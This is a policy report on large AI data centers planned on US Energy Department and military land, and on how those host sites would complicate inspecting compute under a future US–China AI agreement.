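# Military bases and national laboratory sites as hosts for large AI compute

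## The sites, and what a verifier needs to know

Large AI data centers are moving onto land that governments once set aside for nuclear or military use. Since 2025 the United States has offered old uranium plants, laboratory grounds and military bases to private companies for building them, and some other states run their own big computers inside nuclear and military establishments. A *host site* is any military base, nuclear site or national laboratory reservation that has or is planned to have large AI compute (AI chips and the machinery around them). Host sites have fences and secrecy rules, and some have their own power plants, all of which matters if countries ever want to check each other's promises about AI.

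The Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Pike County, Ohio, enriched uranium for decades for the American military and for power reactors, and crews are now cleaning up the contamination. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it was leasing land at the plant to an affiliate of SB Energy, part of the Japanese SoftBank group, for data centers drawing 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. In August OpenAI (2026) announced that it would take about 8 gigawatts, counting only the power that reaches the computers. It cited demand for its products and "frontier training", which means making its most capable models. It expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028.

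The campus's exact location is less clear than the announcements suggest. Forster (2026) reported in *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* that SB Energy's permit applications cover private land outside the old plant. In the autumn the company cut that area from more than 1,000 acres to less than 500. It still plans 10 gigawatts in all and told Forster that other parts of the project are not in this application. So the finished campus will probably straddle the boundary between government and private land, and an inspector might have different rights on each side.

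If the United States and China agreed to report their large clusters of AI chips, or to cap the size of the models they train, Chinese officials would want the Pike County campus on the list early because of its size and OpenAI's plans for it. They would also notice that its landlord is the Energy Department, which is responsible for designing and building American nuclear warheads and says the campus could help "strengthen national defense". A government that expects the worst would ask what else could run there, even though the campus is hardly secret and OpenAI has promised to report its energy and water use every year. American officials would ask the same about a nuclear site in China or Russia.

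### Four kinds of host

How much an outsider can learn depends a good deal on what else happens at the host.

Portsmouth is a *closed nuclear plant under cleanup*. Its main production has ended, leaving contaminated buildings and a lot of flat land, some of which the government can now release. A data center on such land is usually a leased campus, meaning that private investors pay for it and hold the land under a long lease. Some nuclear work continues at Portsmouth, where the company Centrus runs uranium centrifuges on another part of the reservation.

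A *working laboratory* does secret and open research side by side. Lawrence Livermore in California, one of the American weapons laboratories, simulates nuclear explosions on a supercomputer called El Capitan and keeps a smaller machine of the same design for unclassified science. El Capitan sits in a classified enclave, a building or network that only people with security clearance may enter or use, so a visitor without clearance could walk around the smaller machine but not get near El Capitan.

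The commander of an *active base* controls the gate and may close it for reasons unrelated to the data center, such as a weapons test or an alert. The company's buildings stand on land the service does not currently need, while flying, training or storage continues next door.

The *closed nuclear city* is the most opaque of the four. In Sarov, Russia, a guarded perimeter surrounds the whole town, outsiders need a permit to enter, and the main employer is an institute that designs nuclear weapons and has its own supercomputers. A closed city has no commercial tenant that publishes its water use. The United States has had nothing quite like it since Oak Ridge and Los Alamos removed their town gates in the 1940s and 1950s.

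Portsmouth's existing power and water infrastructure makes it attractive to developers. It was one of 16 federal sites that the Energy Department listed in 2025 as possible locations for data centers, according to CBS News in *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. Uranium enrichment used so much electricity that high-capacity transmission lines already reach the site, and OpenAI expects to run the first 800 megawatts largely on the local utility's existing equipment. That is less than a tenth of the planned capacity, and SB Energy has to build gas plants and new 765-kilovolt lines to supply the rest. The developers are also working with the Energy Department to reuse the enrichment plant's water system.

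Another attraction is speed, since the Department of Energy says that leasing federal land helps to fast-track development. In June 2026 the project became the first in its computing category to enter a federal program that gives infrastructure a fixed, public permitting timetable, according to the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026). A company worried about spies stealing its models may also like the fences and patrols at hosts that still have guards, but this security would keep out inspectors too.

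### Chips, training runs and megawatts

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications at once. Analysts usually compare chips to the Nvidia H100, which went on sale in 2022, and measure a cluster of mixed or newer chips in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would do the same work. In a *training run*, thousands of AI chips work together for weeks or months to adjust the numbers inside a model. Running the finished model for users, called *inference*, needs the same sort of chips but much less data traffic between them.

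Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. The largest runs as of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

Chips are small, so they are easier to hide than the electricity they use. A common rule of thumb is that 100,000 H100s need 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The chip itself uses about 0.7 kilowatts, and the rest goes to the processors, memory, fans and network gear around it. Nvidia rates its standard server with eight H100s at about 10.2 kilowatts, or just under 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Cooling the building takes additional power, but servers seldom run at their rated maximum, so the rule is reasonably accurate for a whole site.

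The table applies the rule to a few cluster sizes. The last column gives the time each cluster would take to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming each H100 peaks at 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves 40 percent of that.

| Power | H100s | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 MW | 5,000 | about 2 months |
| 130 MW | 100,000 | about 3 days |
| 800 MW (first phase in Ohio) | 615,000 | about 11 hours |
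| 8,000 MW (OpenAI's share) | 6.2 million | about 1 hour |

The bottom row is purely hypothetical, because nobody would spread so small a job over six million chips. The top row is more worrying for a verifier. A cluster that could repeat one of the biggest training runs of 2024 in two months needs 6.5 megawatts, which a large laboratory or a busy air base could absorb without anyone outside noticing.

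The rule also goes out of date as chips change. Nvidia rates a server with eight B200s, the generation after the H100, at about 14.3 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip, and each B200 does a little more than twice the arithmetic of an H100 at the same precision. A megawatt of B200s therefore holds fewer chips than a megawatt of H100s but does around 1.6 times the work, so an analyst who divides by 1.3 kilowatts will overcount the chips and underestimate their total computing power. The chips that go into the Ohio campus from 2028 will presumably be newer still, which makes 6.2 million H100-equivalents a lower bound for OpenAI's share once it is full.

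### Existence, quantity and use

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines *verification* as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. The verifier may be another state or an international body. A state can do some of this work without permission through *national technical means*, which are its own tools for collecting information remotely, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Wasil and colleagues use the term more broadly to include informants, customs records and bank data. *On-site inspection* does need permission because inspectors must enter the site.

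Whether violations can be detected from outside or only through on-site inspection has determined what a treaty could cover before. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many on-site inspections a year a complete ban on nuclear tests should allow. Washington wanted seven and Moscow offered three (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026). They never reached agreement, and the treaty they signed that August banned tests only in the air, in space and under water, where each side thought it could detect them from outside. Underground tests remained legal under the treaty.

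A verifier needs to find out whether a host site has an AI compute cluster, how many chips the cluster holds, and what those chips are running.

A verifier can easily confirm that the Ohio campus exists, because its owners advertise it. An undeclared cluster, which a state has not reported even though an agreement requires it to, is harder to find. Wasil and colleagues think infrared imaging is promising for this, because chips give off heat that is difficult to mask. They also list ways to evade it, such as building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or putting the data center inside a power plant. A host site with its own reactor or gas turbines already resembles the last of these, even if nobody planned it as concealment.

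Scher and Thiergart would rather not rely on finding hidden buildings. They propose tracking chips from the few factories that make them and continuing to monitor them afterwards. One of their reasons is that developers are getting better at training a single model across several distant data centers, so a violator could use many modest clusters instead of one conspicuous one. Their approach depends heavily on tracking the supply chain, and chips secretly moved into a closed city before the counting began would not appear in the factory records.

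A site's power use gives a first estimate of how many chips it holds. Wasil and colleagues warn that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations, and on a shared site the analyst must also work out how much of the power goes to the chips. Inspectors can get a more accurate number by entering the site, counting the chips, and leaving cameras to check that none are moved. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately, given access. Their alternative is to locate chips remotely. Servers around the world query a chip, the chip signs its reply with a private key, and the delay limits how far it can be from each server. This might suit a secret site well, since it can reveal a chip's general location and nothing about the building. It fails if someone extracts the key, because another device could then answer in the chip's place.

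Use is the hardest of the three to verify. In one approach that Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator logs what every chip did and shows that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden run. On the same assumptions as in the table, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so its operator would have to account for more than 99 percent of them to rule out a single such run. Checking the log could mean re-running samples of the work in a data center that both sides trust, but no such data center exists. The log itself would also be secret at a weapons laboratory.

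A cruder method would require less access, since inspectors would need to see the cables but not any code. They could require that chips sit in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. The slow links could carry text for users but not the data that chips must exchange during a large training run.

Scher and Thiergart concede that most of the technical methods they survey need years of development, but they think access can often substitute for technology. For example, an inspector in the room can replace a tamper-proof chip that nobody has built yet. This substitution is harder at military bases and national laboratories because they restrict access.

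### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No published agreement appears to give foreign inspectors the right to enter any AI data center. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of military and nuclear sites, but only to look for chemical weapons. Talks between the United States and China, the two largest holders of AI chips, have so far produced a dialogue and a hotline.

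When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. China's State Council confirmed the arrangement in almost the same words, with "AI" in place of "SI", as ChinaTechNews staff (2026) reported in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. By early November, the two governments also planned to use the dialogue to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These methods test how models behave, so sharing them would not reveal where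 either country's chips are or how many it has.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Soon afterwards, Thorbecke argued in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as secondary.

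The most specific news came from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who told CNBC that Trump and Xi both wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that would work. The promise concerns the use of AI that armed forces guard most closely, and no satellite picture or chip count could show whether an officer had approved a strike.

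In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects them to discuss tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

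## How Energy Department sites were chosen and leased

To lease land for data centers, the Energy Department asks companies what they want, picks sites, invites proposals, chooses a developer and then negotiates the lease. Since April 2025 it has named developers for three sites, where the planned data centers total 12.8 gigawatts. None of that capacity had been built by early December 2026. At Portsmouth, the most advanced of the three sites, crews were still preparing the ground in November.

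### From 16 sites to four

Donald Trump's 2025 executive orders set the policy. Two from January, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* and *Unleashing American Energy*, stated broad aims, and one from May promoted advanced reactors for national security. In the July order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, Trump told the Commerce Department to launch an initiative to support new projects financially and the Environmental Protection Agency to streamline permits, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025).

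The July order covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, enough for about 77,000 H100s at 1.3 kilowatts per chip. That threshold makes sense for an order about speeding up big construction projects, but it would be far too high for a treaty. A cluster of 5,000 H100s is big enough to worry a verifier, yet it needs about a fifteenth as much power and would fall below the threshold.

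Before that order, in April 2025, the Department of Energy published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands*, a non-binding questionnaire for industry. The department asked whether companies would like to build and run AI data centers on its land, what technology they would use and how the economics might work. Replies were due by May 7. The department hoped that construction would begin by the end of 2025 and that the first data centers would be operating by the end of 2027.

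The Department of Energy's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025) lists 16 possible sites. Five matter most for what followed: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and the old uranium plants at Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio. Four others belong to the nuclear weapons program: the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories, the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads, and the Kansas City campus, which makes non-nuclear parts for warheads. The remaining seven are laboratories that do mostly civilian research: Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Pacific Northwest, Princeton Plasma Physics, the National Energy Technology Laboratory and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory.

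On July 24, 2025, the Department of Energy picked its Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River sites. It gave only general reasons in *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025), calling the four sites well suited to large data centers, new power plants and other infrastructure. It said it was still evaluating other sites.

The four sites in the July announcement included Oak Ridge, which has no leased campus in development, but not Portsmouth, which has by far the largest. A foreign analyst who used the announcement to choose which sites to watch would have missed Portsmouth.

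### What the department offered

Different parts of the department ran the competitions. The Office of Nuclear Energy opened the first, for Idaho, on September 8, 2025. Invitations for Oak Ridge, Savannah River and Paducah followed in the autumn. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency within the department that maintains the warhead stockpile, issued the Savannah River invitation. Anyone who wanted to inspect a data center there would therefore be dealing with a weapons agency as landlord.

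The basic terms were similar at every site. Applicants would build, run and eventually dismantle the data center, and they had to arrange their own grid connection. According to Nuclear News, the department said it would judge them on the readiness of their technology, their finances and their plans for getting permits.

*DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the three periods the department expected each Idaho lease to have. The developer would first get 6 to 18 months to settle the design, raise money, obtain permits and order equipment with long delivery times. Construction would take another one to two years. The developer could then operate the site for at least ten years, and the department would consider renewals after a formal review. After the lease ended, the developer would have an agreed time to remove its buildings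 and restore the land.

The first two periods total 18 to 42 months. The department planned to announce its Idaho selection on December 19, 2025. If it had signed a lease that day, a data center could have opened between mid-2027 and mid-2029, so the original target of operating by the end of 2027 left little room for delay.

Under these terms, the government keeps the land and the developer owns whatever it puts there. The department contributes no money through the lease program, though a developer may apply separately to the department's loan and grid offices. The department receives rent, mainly in cash. Applicants could also offer payment in kind and propose to supply the department with computing or power.

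Accepting computing as payment would complicate verification. If the department used some of the chips in a commercial building for weapons work, the operator might have to withhold logs that it could otherwise show an inspector. None of the three developers has announced such an arrangement, but the Idaho invitation listed national security among the missions a project might support.

Applicants for an Idaho lease could propose a data center with its own power plant, a data center that would open quickly and add power and capacity later, or a power project without a data center. The department offered about 44,000 acres, nearly 70 square miles, and gave priority to data centers with new kinds of energy such as advanced reactors or enhanced geothermal wells, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025).

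The table shows where the five sites stood in early December 2026. All the power figures are plans.

| Site | Federal land | Developer | Data center | Generation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 189 acres for the first phase, with much more private land next door | SB Energy | 10 GW | 10 GW, of which 9.2 GW gas | Early groundwork; federal lease still incomplete in August 2026 |
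| Paducah, Kentucky | Parts of a site of about 3,550 acres | Brookfield for the data center, NextEra for the power | 1.8 GW | 2 GW gas, with up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Developers chosen July 2026; completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 3,103 acres on offer in ten tracts | Amentum | 1 GW | About 2 GW, first gas and later nuclear | Chosen for lease talks in July 2026 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 245 acres on offer in two parcels | None | None | None | Department turning proposals down for now |
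| Idaho | About 44,000 acres on offer | None announced | None announced | None announced | Selection expected December 2025; no result announced |

### Portsmouth came with a trade deal

The Department of Energy described competitions for Paducah and Savannah River, but none for Portsmouth. It presented the Ohio project in March 2026 as part of a trade agreement in which Japan had committed to invest $550 billion in the United States. Of that, $33.3 billion would pay for the gas plants, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026).

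In exchange for its place there, SB Energy also promised to pay for faster cleanup of the uranium plant, put $40 million into the surrounding communities, and cover $4.2 billion of new transmission with the utility AEP Ohio, according to the Department of Energy. In its March announcements, the department gave no figure for the rent or for SB Energy's share of the cleanup bill, so it is hard to say whether the government got a good price for the land.

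It is also unclear how much of the campus will stand on that land. In March the Department of Energy expected the first phase to occupy 189 acres of the Portsmouth site, according to its *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026). But when SB Energy applied for faster federal permitting a few months later, it said the whole 10-gigawatt complex would be on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the site. In its *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center*, the company requested no permitting help from the Energy Department "at this time".

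The Permitting Council, the federal agency that accepted the application, described the Portsmouth project as using a mixture of government land at the nuclear site and private land nearby. *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) reports that SB Energy, in a later filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, said it expected a substantial majority of the buildings to be off Energy Department property. The filing is probably the best guide, since a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors.

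A building on ordinary private land could be easier to verify, because it has no nuclear secrets around it and an inspector could perhaps reach it without crossing the reservation. But the Energy Department has less control over it. If the United States ever agreed to admit foreign inspectors, the department could use its leases to require that they be let in. SB Energy's own land has no federal lease to amend, so the government would need a law or some other contract. The Idaho terms that McDonald and colleagues summarized did not deal with inspection by outsiders.

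The same securities filing lists 17 planned buildings with 8,024 megawatts for computing equipment. Nine have a combined 4,248 megawatts and the other eight have 3,776, or 472 megawatts per building in both groups. An inspector who could enter only one building would still see a very large cluster, because a building of that size could run about 363,000 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁵ operations in about 19 hours on the assumptions used earlier.

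OpenAI has signed up for all 17 buildings on the 10-gigawatt campus. Its 8-gigawatt figure excludes cooling and other overheads, and *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investment newsletter, puts the buildings' total draw at about 10 gigawatts. OpenAI will therefore probably be the only company using the campus, which would make verification simpler because there would be only one set of logs to check.

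SB Energy will build, own and operate the buildings and lease them to OpenAI for 20 years, with Nvidia as the only supplier of AI computing equipment, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026). Nvidia is also providing credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts, presumably the group of nine buildings, and has an option to do the same for the rest.

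Cape Fear Advisors found in SB Energy's filing that the gas plants are to have yet another owner, a joint venture between the US Commerce Department and an entity of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, and that a SoftBank affiliate is to operate them. If that happens, the US government will own part of the data center's power supply but no part of the data center itself. It might then have its own records of the plants' electricity output, which could be useful to a verifier if the government were willing to share them.

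The Permitting Council called the project a "frontier training AI data center", but the phrase describes a plan and doesn't restrict the tenant to training. OpenAI could use the same chips to answer customers' questions, and the split between the two uses could change from month to month.

### Paducah and Savannah River

The department invited offers for Paducah in November 2025 and announced its choices the following July. The investment firm Brookfield is to develop and operate the data center, and the energy company NextEra is to build and own the power plant and batteries. The partners plan to spend more than $100 billion of private money and expect to finish in 2031, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). That is more than $55 billion per gigawatt of data center, so the total presumably includes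 the chips as well as the buildings and power supply.

The planned 1.8 gigawatts would power about 1.4 million H100s. The department did not name a company that would use them. Brookfield is an investor and does not train AI models, so the future tenant matters more to a verifier than the developer does. The tenant could be one AI laboratory, as in Ohio, or a cloud company that rents chips to hundreds of customers, whose work would be much harder for an inspector to account for.

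Like Portsmouth, Paducah is a closed nuclear plant with decades of cleanup ahead. It shut in 2013, and the department expects demolition and treatment of contaminated groundwater to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). If that schedule holds, cleanup will continue for more than 30 years after the data center opens. Inspectors would have to work around contaminated areas and radiation rules, which would give a host that wanted to delay them a ready and sometimes genuine excuse.

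Savannah River is a more sensitive site. Its five reactors made about 36 tonnes of plutonium for American weapons between 1953 and 1988. The site now handles nuclear waste and surplus nuclear materials and has a national laboratory, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The NNSA offered developers 3,103 acres, less than 2 percent of the site's 310 square miles. A data center there would probably have a lot of restricted government land around it, unlike most of the planned buildings in Ohio.

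The NNSA chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, on July 20, 2026. Amentum's computing partner is DC BLOX, which builds digital infrastructure. They propose 1 gigawatt of data center capacity, enough for about 770,000 H100s, and roughly 2 gigawatts of on-site generation, which would start with natural gas and later move to nuclear power. Neither company is known for training AI models, so here too it is unclear who would eventually use the computing capacity.

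### Oak Ridge and Idaho

Oak Ridge is probably the most famous site on the list, because it enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs. The department promoted two parcels there in October 2025. One was 95 acres west of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The other was 150 acres at the East Tennessee Technology Park, and more than half of it lay inside the Manhattan Project National Historical Park, on the site of the former K-25 uranium plant.

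Companies submitted proposals before the December 1 deadline. By August 2026 the department was turning them down for the time being, according to a spokesman cited in Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. The spokesman said the department wanted to concentrate on Portsmouth and Paducah, and gave no other reason. He added that it had not ruled out large data centers at Oak Ridge later. Both counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers, but these may have had little to do with the decision because they do not apply within the city, which has its own planning rules.

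This affects only private campuses. Oak Ridge National Laboratory runs its own supercomputers, and the government can expand them without inviting a developer or negotiating a lease.

Idaho's first round of applications closed on November 7, 2025, and the department expected to choose a month and a half later. It appears not to have announced a selection in the year since. It may have rejected the applications, or it may still be in talks. The department said at the start that it would accept later applications on a rolling basis, so the offer may still be open.

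If the Idaho project did go ahead, it would be worth watching. The department favored proposals that combined AI with new reactors, and a data center beside its own reactor, deep inside a nuclear reservation, would be among the harder kinds for outsiders to assess.

### What a selection commits anyone to

A company that is selected can begin negotiating a lease. The NNSA (2026) said that its selection of Amentum "does not constitute a final lease award". The two sides must still agree on terms, and the project must pass safety and security evaluations and obtain permits and other federal approvals. Either side could presumably withdraw before signing. The lease would be phased, so signing it might not release all the land at once.

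The Paducah project also needs Kentucky's Public Service Commission to approve the contract under which local utilities would supply the campus. The department was still working on the federal lease a month after it announced the developers.

The same was true of Portsmouth, although cabinet members had broken ground there in March. The department wrote then that SB Energy "is leasing" federal land, but in late August the Oak Ridge spokesman told Pounds that the department was focusing on completing and signing leases at both Portsmouth and Paducah. At least some of the Ohio paperwork was therefore unfinished five months after the ceremony, and it is unclear whether the department has signed it since.

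OpenAI's leases with SB Energy are firmer, but either company can also end them under certain conditions. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI can terminate if SB Energy misses certain milestones, and SB Energy can if the promised credit support does not arrive in time. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion in case the tenant becomes insolvent or stops paying. SB Energy has built many power projects, but its data centers brought in only $2 million in the first nine months of 2026.

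The gas plants are even less certain. SB Energy told the Permitting Council that the Commerce Department had awarded the plants funding under the trade agreement. But according to Cape Fear Advisors, the company stated in its securities filing that it had signed no agreement, binding or otherwise, with any government body about funding, building, owning or running them. In November it described the plants as "not yet financed or constructed". Most of the 10 gigawatts cannot operate without new power, so forecasts of future chips should treat the later phases in Ohio as speculative for now.

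SB Energy told Forster in November that grading was starting on a limited area and that construction of the first 800 megawatts would begin before the end of the year. Cape Fear Advisors found that satellite pictures taken up to November 10 showed cleared land near the first two buildings but no foundations.

The department wanted construction to start by the end of 2025 and computers to be running by the end of 2027. Portsmouth is about a year behind on the first date and will miss the second, because its first capacity is due in 2028. Its later phases run until 2032. Paducah will be about four years late if it opens on its current schedule. Portsmouth's first 800 megawatts are about 6 percent of the capacity announced at the three sites, and they will have no chips to inspect for at least another year.

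## How military bases are leased for data centers

Since October 2025, the US Army and Air Force have looked for companies to build commercial data centers at 19 bases. They have announced developers for only two, Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. As of the end of November 2026, the Army does not appear to have signed either lease.

As at Energy Department sites, the government would keep the land and the company would own the buildings. The military branches use an *enhanced-use lease*, which rents out land they don't currently need. The tenant pays in money, services or goods such as power or computing.

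### How an enhanced-use lease works

Section 2667 of Title 10 of the US Code (10 U.S.C. 2667) allows the secretary of a military department to lease out property that the department controls, does not currently need and has not declared excess. This "non-excess" property is idle now but may be useful to the service later. Excess property, which an agency has given up for good, is disposed of through a separate process.

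By default, the law limits these leases to five years and requires a clause that lets the secretary revoke them at any time. The secretary can waive both rules to promote national defense or the public interest. Lenders would not finance a data center on land that the military could take back at any time, so the services offer much longer terms and will presumably have to restrict revocation too.

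A military service first chooses a parcel of land. At Fort Bliss, the Army reduced the area for cultural and environmental reasons before advertising it, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*. An Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the Army also considers a base's mission and the effect on the community.

The service then invites proposals. In a January 2026 notice reproduced by SAM Daily (2026), the Army sought companies to design, finance, build, own, operate and eventually dismantle data centers at four bases. Applicants had to explain where their water, power and telecommunications would come from, and submit a plan for guarding against physical, cyber and supply-chain threats.

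The winner gets the exclusive right to negotiate a lease. The US Army Corps of Engineers, the Army's construction and real estate arm, handles the negotiations and provides technical help, including environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major decision before making it. The Air Force says it will complete this review before signing any lease.

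The Army determines the fair market value of the lease, and the rent must be worth at least that much. The tenant can pay in cash, in kind, or both. Under the law, payment in kind can include repairs, new buildings, utilities, and services related to activities on the leased land. Computing presumably counts as such a service.

The government may also keep the right to inspect its tenant's activities, according to Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026). That right belongs to the government as landlord and would extend to a foreign inspector only if the lease included a clause allowing it. A 50-year lease signed in 2027 without such a clause would run until 2077, and the Army would have to bargain with its tenant to add one.

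The table lists the offers so far, including one for power plants alone.

| Offer | Bases | What companies could build | Lease term | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, October 2025 | Arnold, Davis-Monthan, Edwards, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst, Robins | Data centers of 100 MW or more | Up to 50 years | No developer announced |
| Army, January 2026 | Fort Bliss, Fort Bragg, Fort Hood, Dugway | Data centers | 50 years | Developers chosen for Fort Bliss and Dugway |
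| Air Force, February 2026 | Clear, Eielson, Elmendorf-Richardson | Data centers (inquiry only) | Not set | No formal offer announced |
| Army, June 2026 | Seven bases in the Northeast and Maryland | Power plants | Long-term | Developers chosen for six installations in September |
| Army, November 2026 | Nine bases | Power plants, with or without data centers | 25 years, extendable | Proposals due January 18, 2027 |

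### Fort Bliss and Dugway

On March 26, 2026, the Army chose the investment firm Carlyle for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss. It chose CyrusOne, a data center company owned by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage, for about 1,201 acres at Dugway. Each parcel is roughly two square miles. According to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026), the companies will pay for everything from construction to removal, at no upfront cost to taxpayers.

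The Army expects Fort Bliss to begin operating in fiscal year 2027 and Dugway in fiscal year 2029. Fiscal year 2027 ends in September 2027, so Carlyle has until then to open at least part of its Fort Bliss campus. EconoTimes' *Army Opens Nine Sites to Power and Data Center Proposals* (2026) described the March selections as permission to negotiate, with no finalized lease. If Carlyle is still negotiating, it has under ten months to sign a lease, finish the environmental work and get a first building running. That would be very fast, and the opening will probably be delayed.

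Cost estimates are rough. Bloomberg Law's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reported that the companies would invest billions of dollars in each project. 李's *以土地换算力* ("Trading Land for Computing Power"), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, gives the newspaper's estimate as about $2 billion per project.

The Army's announcement did not give either campus's power capacity, the number a verifier would most want, but the cost allows a rough estimate. The developers at Paducah plan to spend more than $55 billion per gigawatt, presumably including chips. At that rate, $2 billion would buy only about 36 megawatts, enough for about 28,000 H100s. If the $2 billion covers only buildings and power equipment, and tenants supply the chips, each campus could be several times larger.

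Even then, it would be tiny compared with the 10 gigawatts planned in Ohio. But 28,000 H100s is still far more than the 5,000 that would be enough to worry a verifier.

The two hosts are also very different places to inspect. Fort Bliss is a large, busy post next to El Paso, while Dugway is a remote range of about 800,000 acres where the Army tests defenses against chemical and biological weapons. The CyrusOne parcel takes up less than 0.2 percent of Dugway, and a visitor might have to cross a lot of restricted land to reach it.

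### Trading land for computing

The Army wants computing in return for its land. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Army would receive a dedicated portion of each data center's computing power for AI-driven weapons systems and decision-making platforms. Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* reported that the developers may sell the rest commercially and that the Army had not announced key contract terms.

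The size of the Army's portion is one of those terms, and the rent rule sets only a low minimum for it. If the Fort Bliss land would rent for $1,000 an acre per year, or about $1.4 million in all, and an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the land rent would pay for about 80 chips running all year. At ten times that land rent, it would pay for about 800. The law does not require the Army to ask for more than the minimum, but it may have asked for far more, since its land could save a developer years of looking for a site.

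It is also unclear whether military and commercial work would share buildings. 李 describes the Army's long-term aim as a campus that combines commercial computing, sensitive military data processing and its own power supply. On such a campus, the Army could use its own buildings, a locked hall in a shared building, or rented time on the same chips as other customers.

A separate Army building would be the easiest of these arrangements for an inspector to handle. The inspector could count the commercial chips, read their logs, and negotiate separately over the Army's building. If the Army shared chips with commercial customers, the operator might have to black out the Army's jobs in the logs, and an inspector could not tell whether a blacked-out week had gone to logistics software or to part of a forbidden training run. Even a small Army share could cause this problem, because a forbidden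 run might need less than 1 percent of a large site's annual chip-hours.

### The November 2026 offer at nine bases

The Army gives priority to power in its newest offer, a request for proposals that it issued on November 19, 2026, and posted four days later. The offer covers nine installations. Four are depots or arsenals: Pine Bluff in Arkansas, Blue Grass in Kentucky, Sierra in California and Tooele in Utah. The other five are Fort Hood in Texas, Fort Bragg in North Carolina, Fort Rucker in Alabama, Fort McCoy in Wisconsin and Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington. International inspectors have already monitored the destruction of chemical weapons at Blue Grass, Pine Bluff and Tooele.

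Fort Bragg and Fort Hood were also in the January round, but the Army named no developer for either in March. The Army's new terms are quite different. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that leases would last 25 years, with a possible extension. The Army prefers a power plant and a data center together, but will consider a power plant by itself. It wrote that proposals for a data center alone "will not be considered" (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*).

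This rule is probably meant to protect the base's own electricity supply. If the public grid fails, the developer must restore power to the base within one hour and maintain it for at least 14 days, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). A data center that took all its power from the grid could not help provide this backup power.

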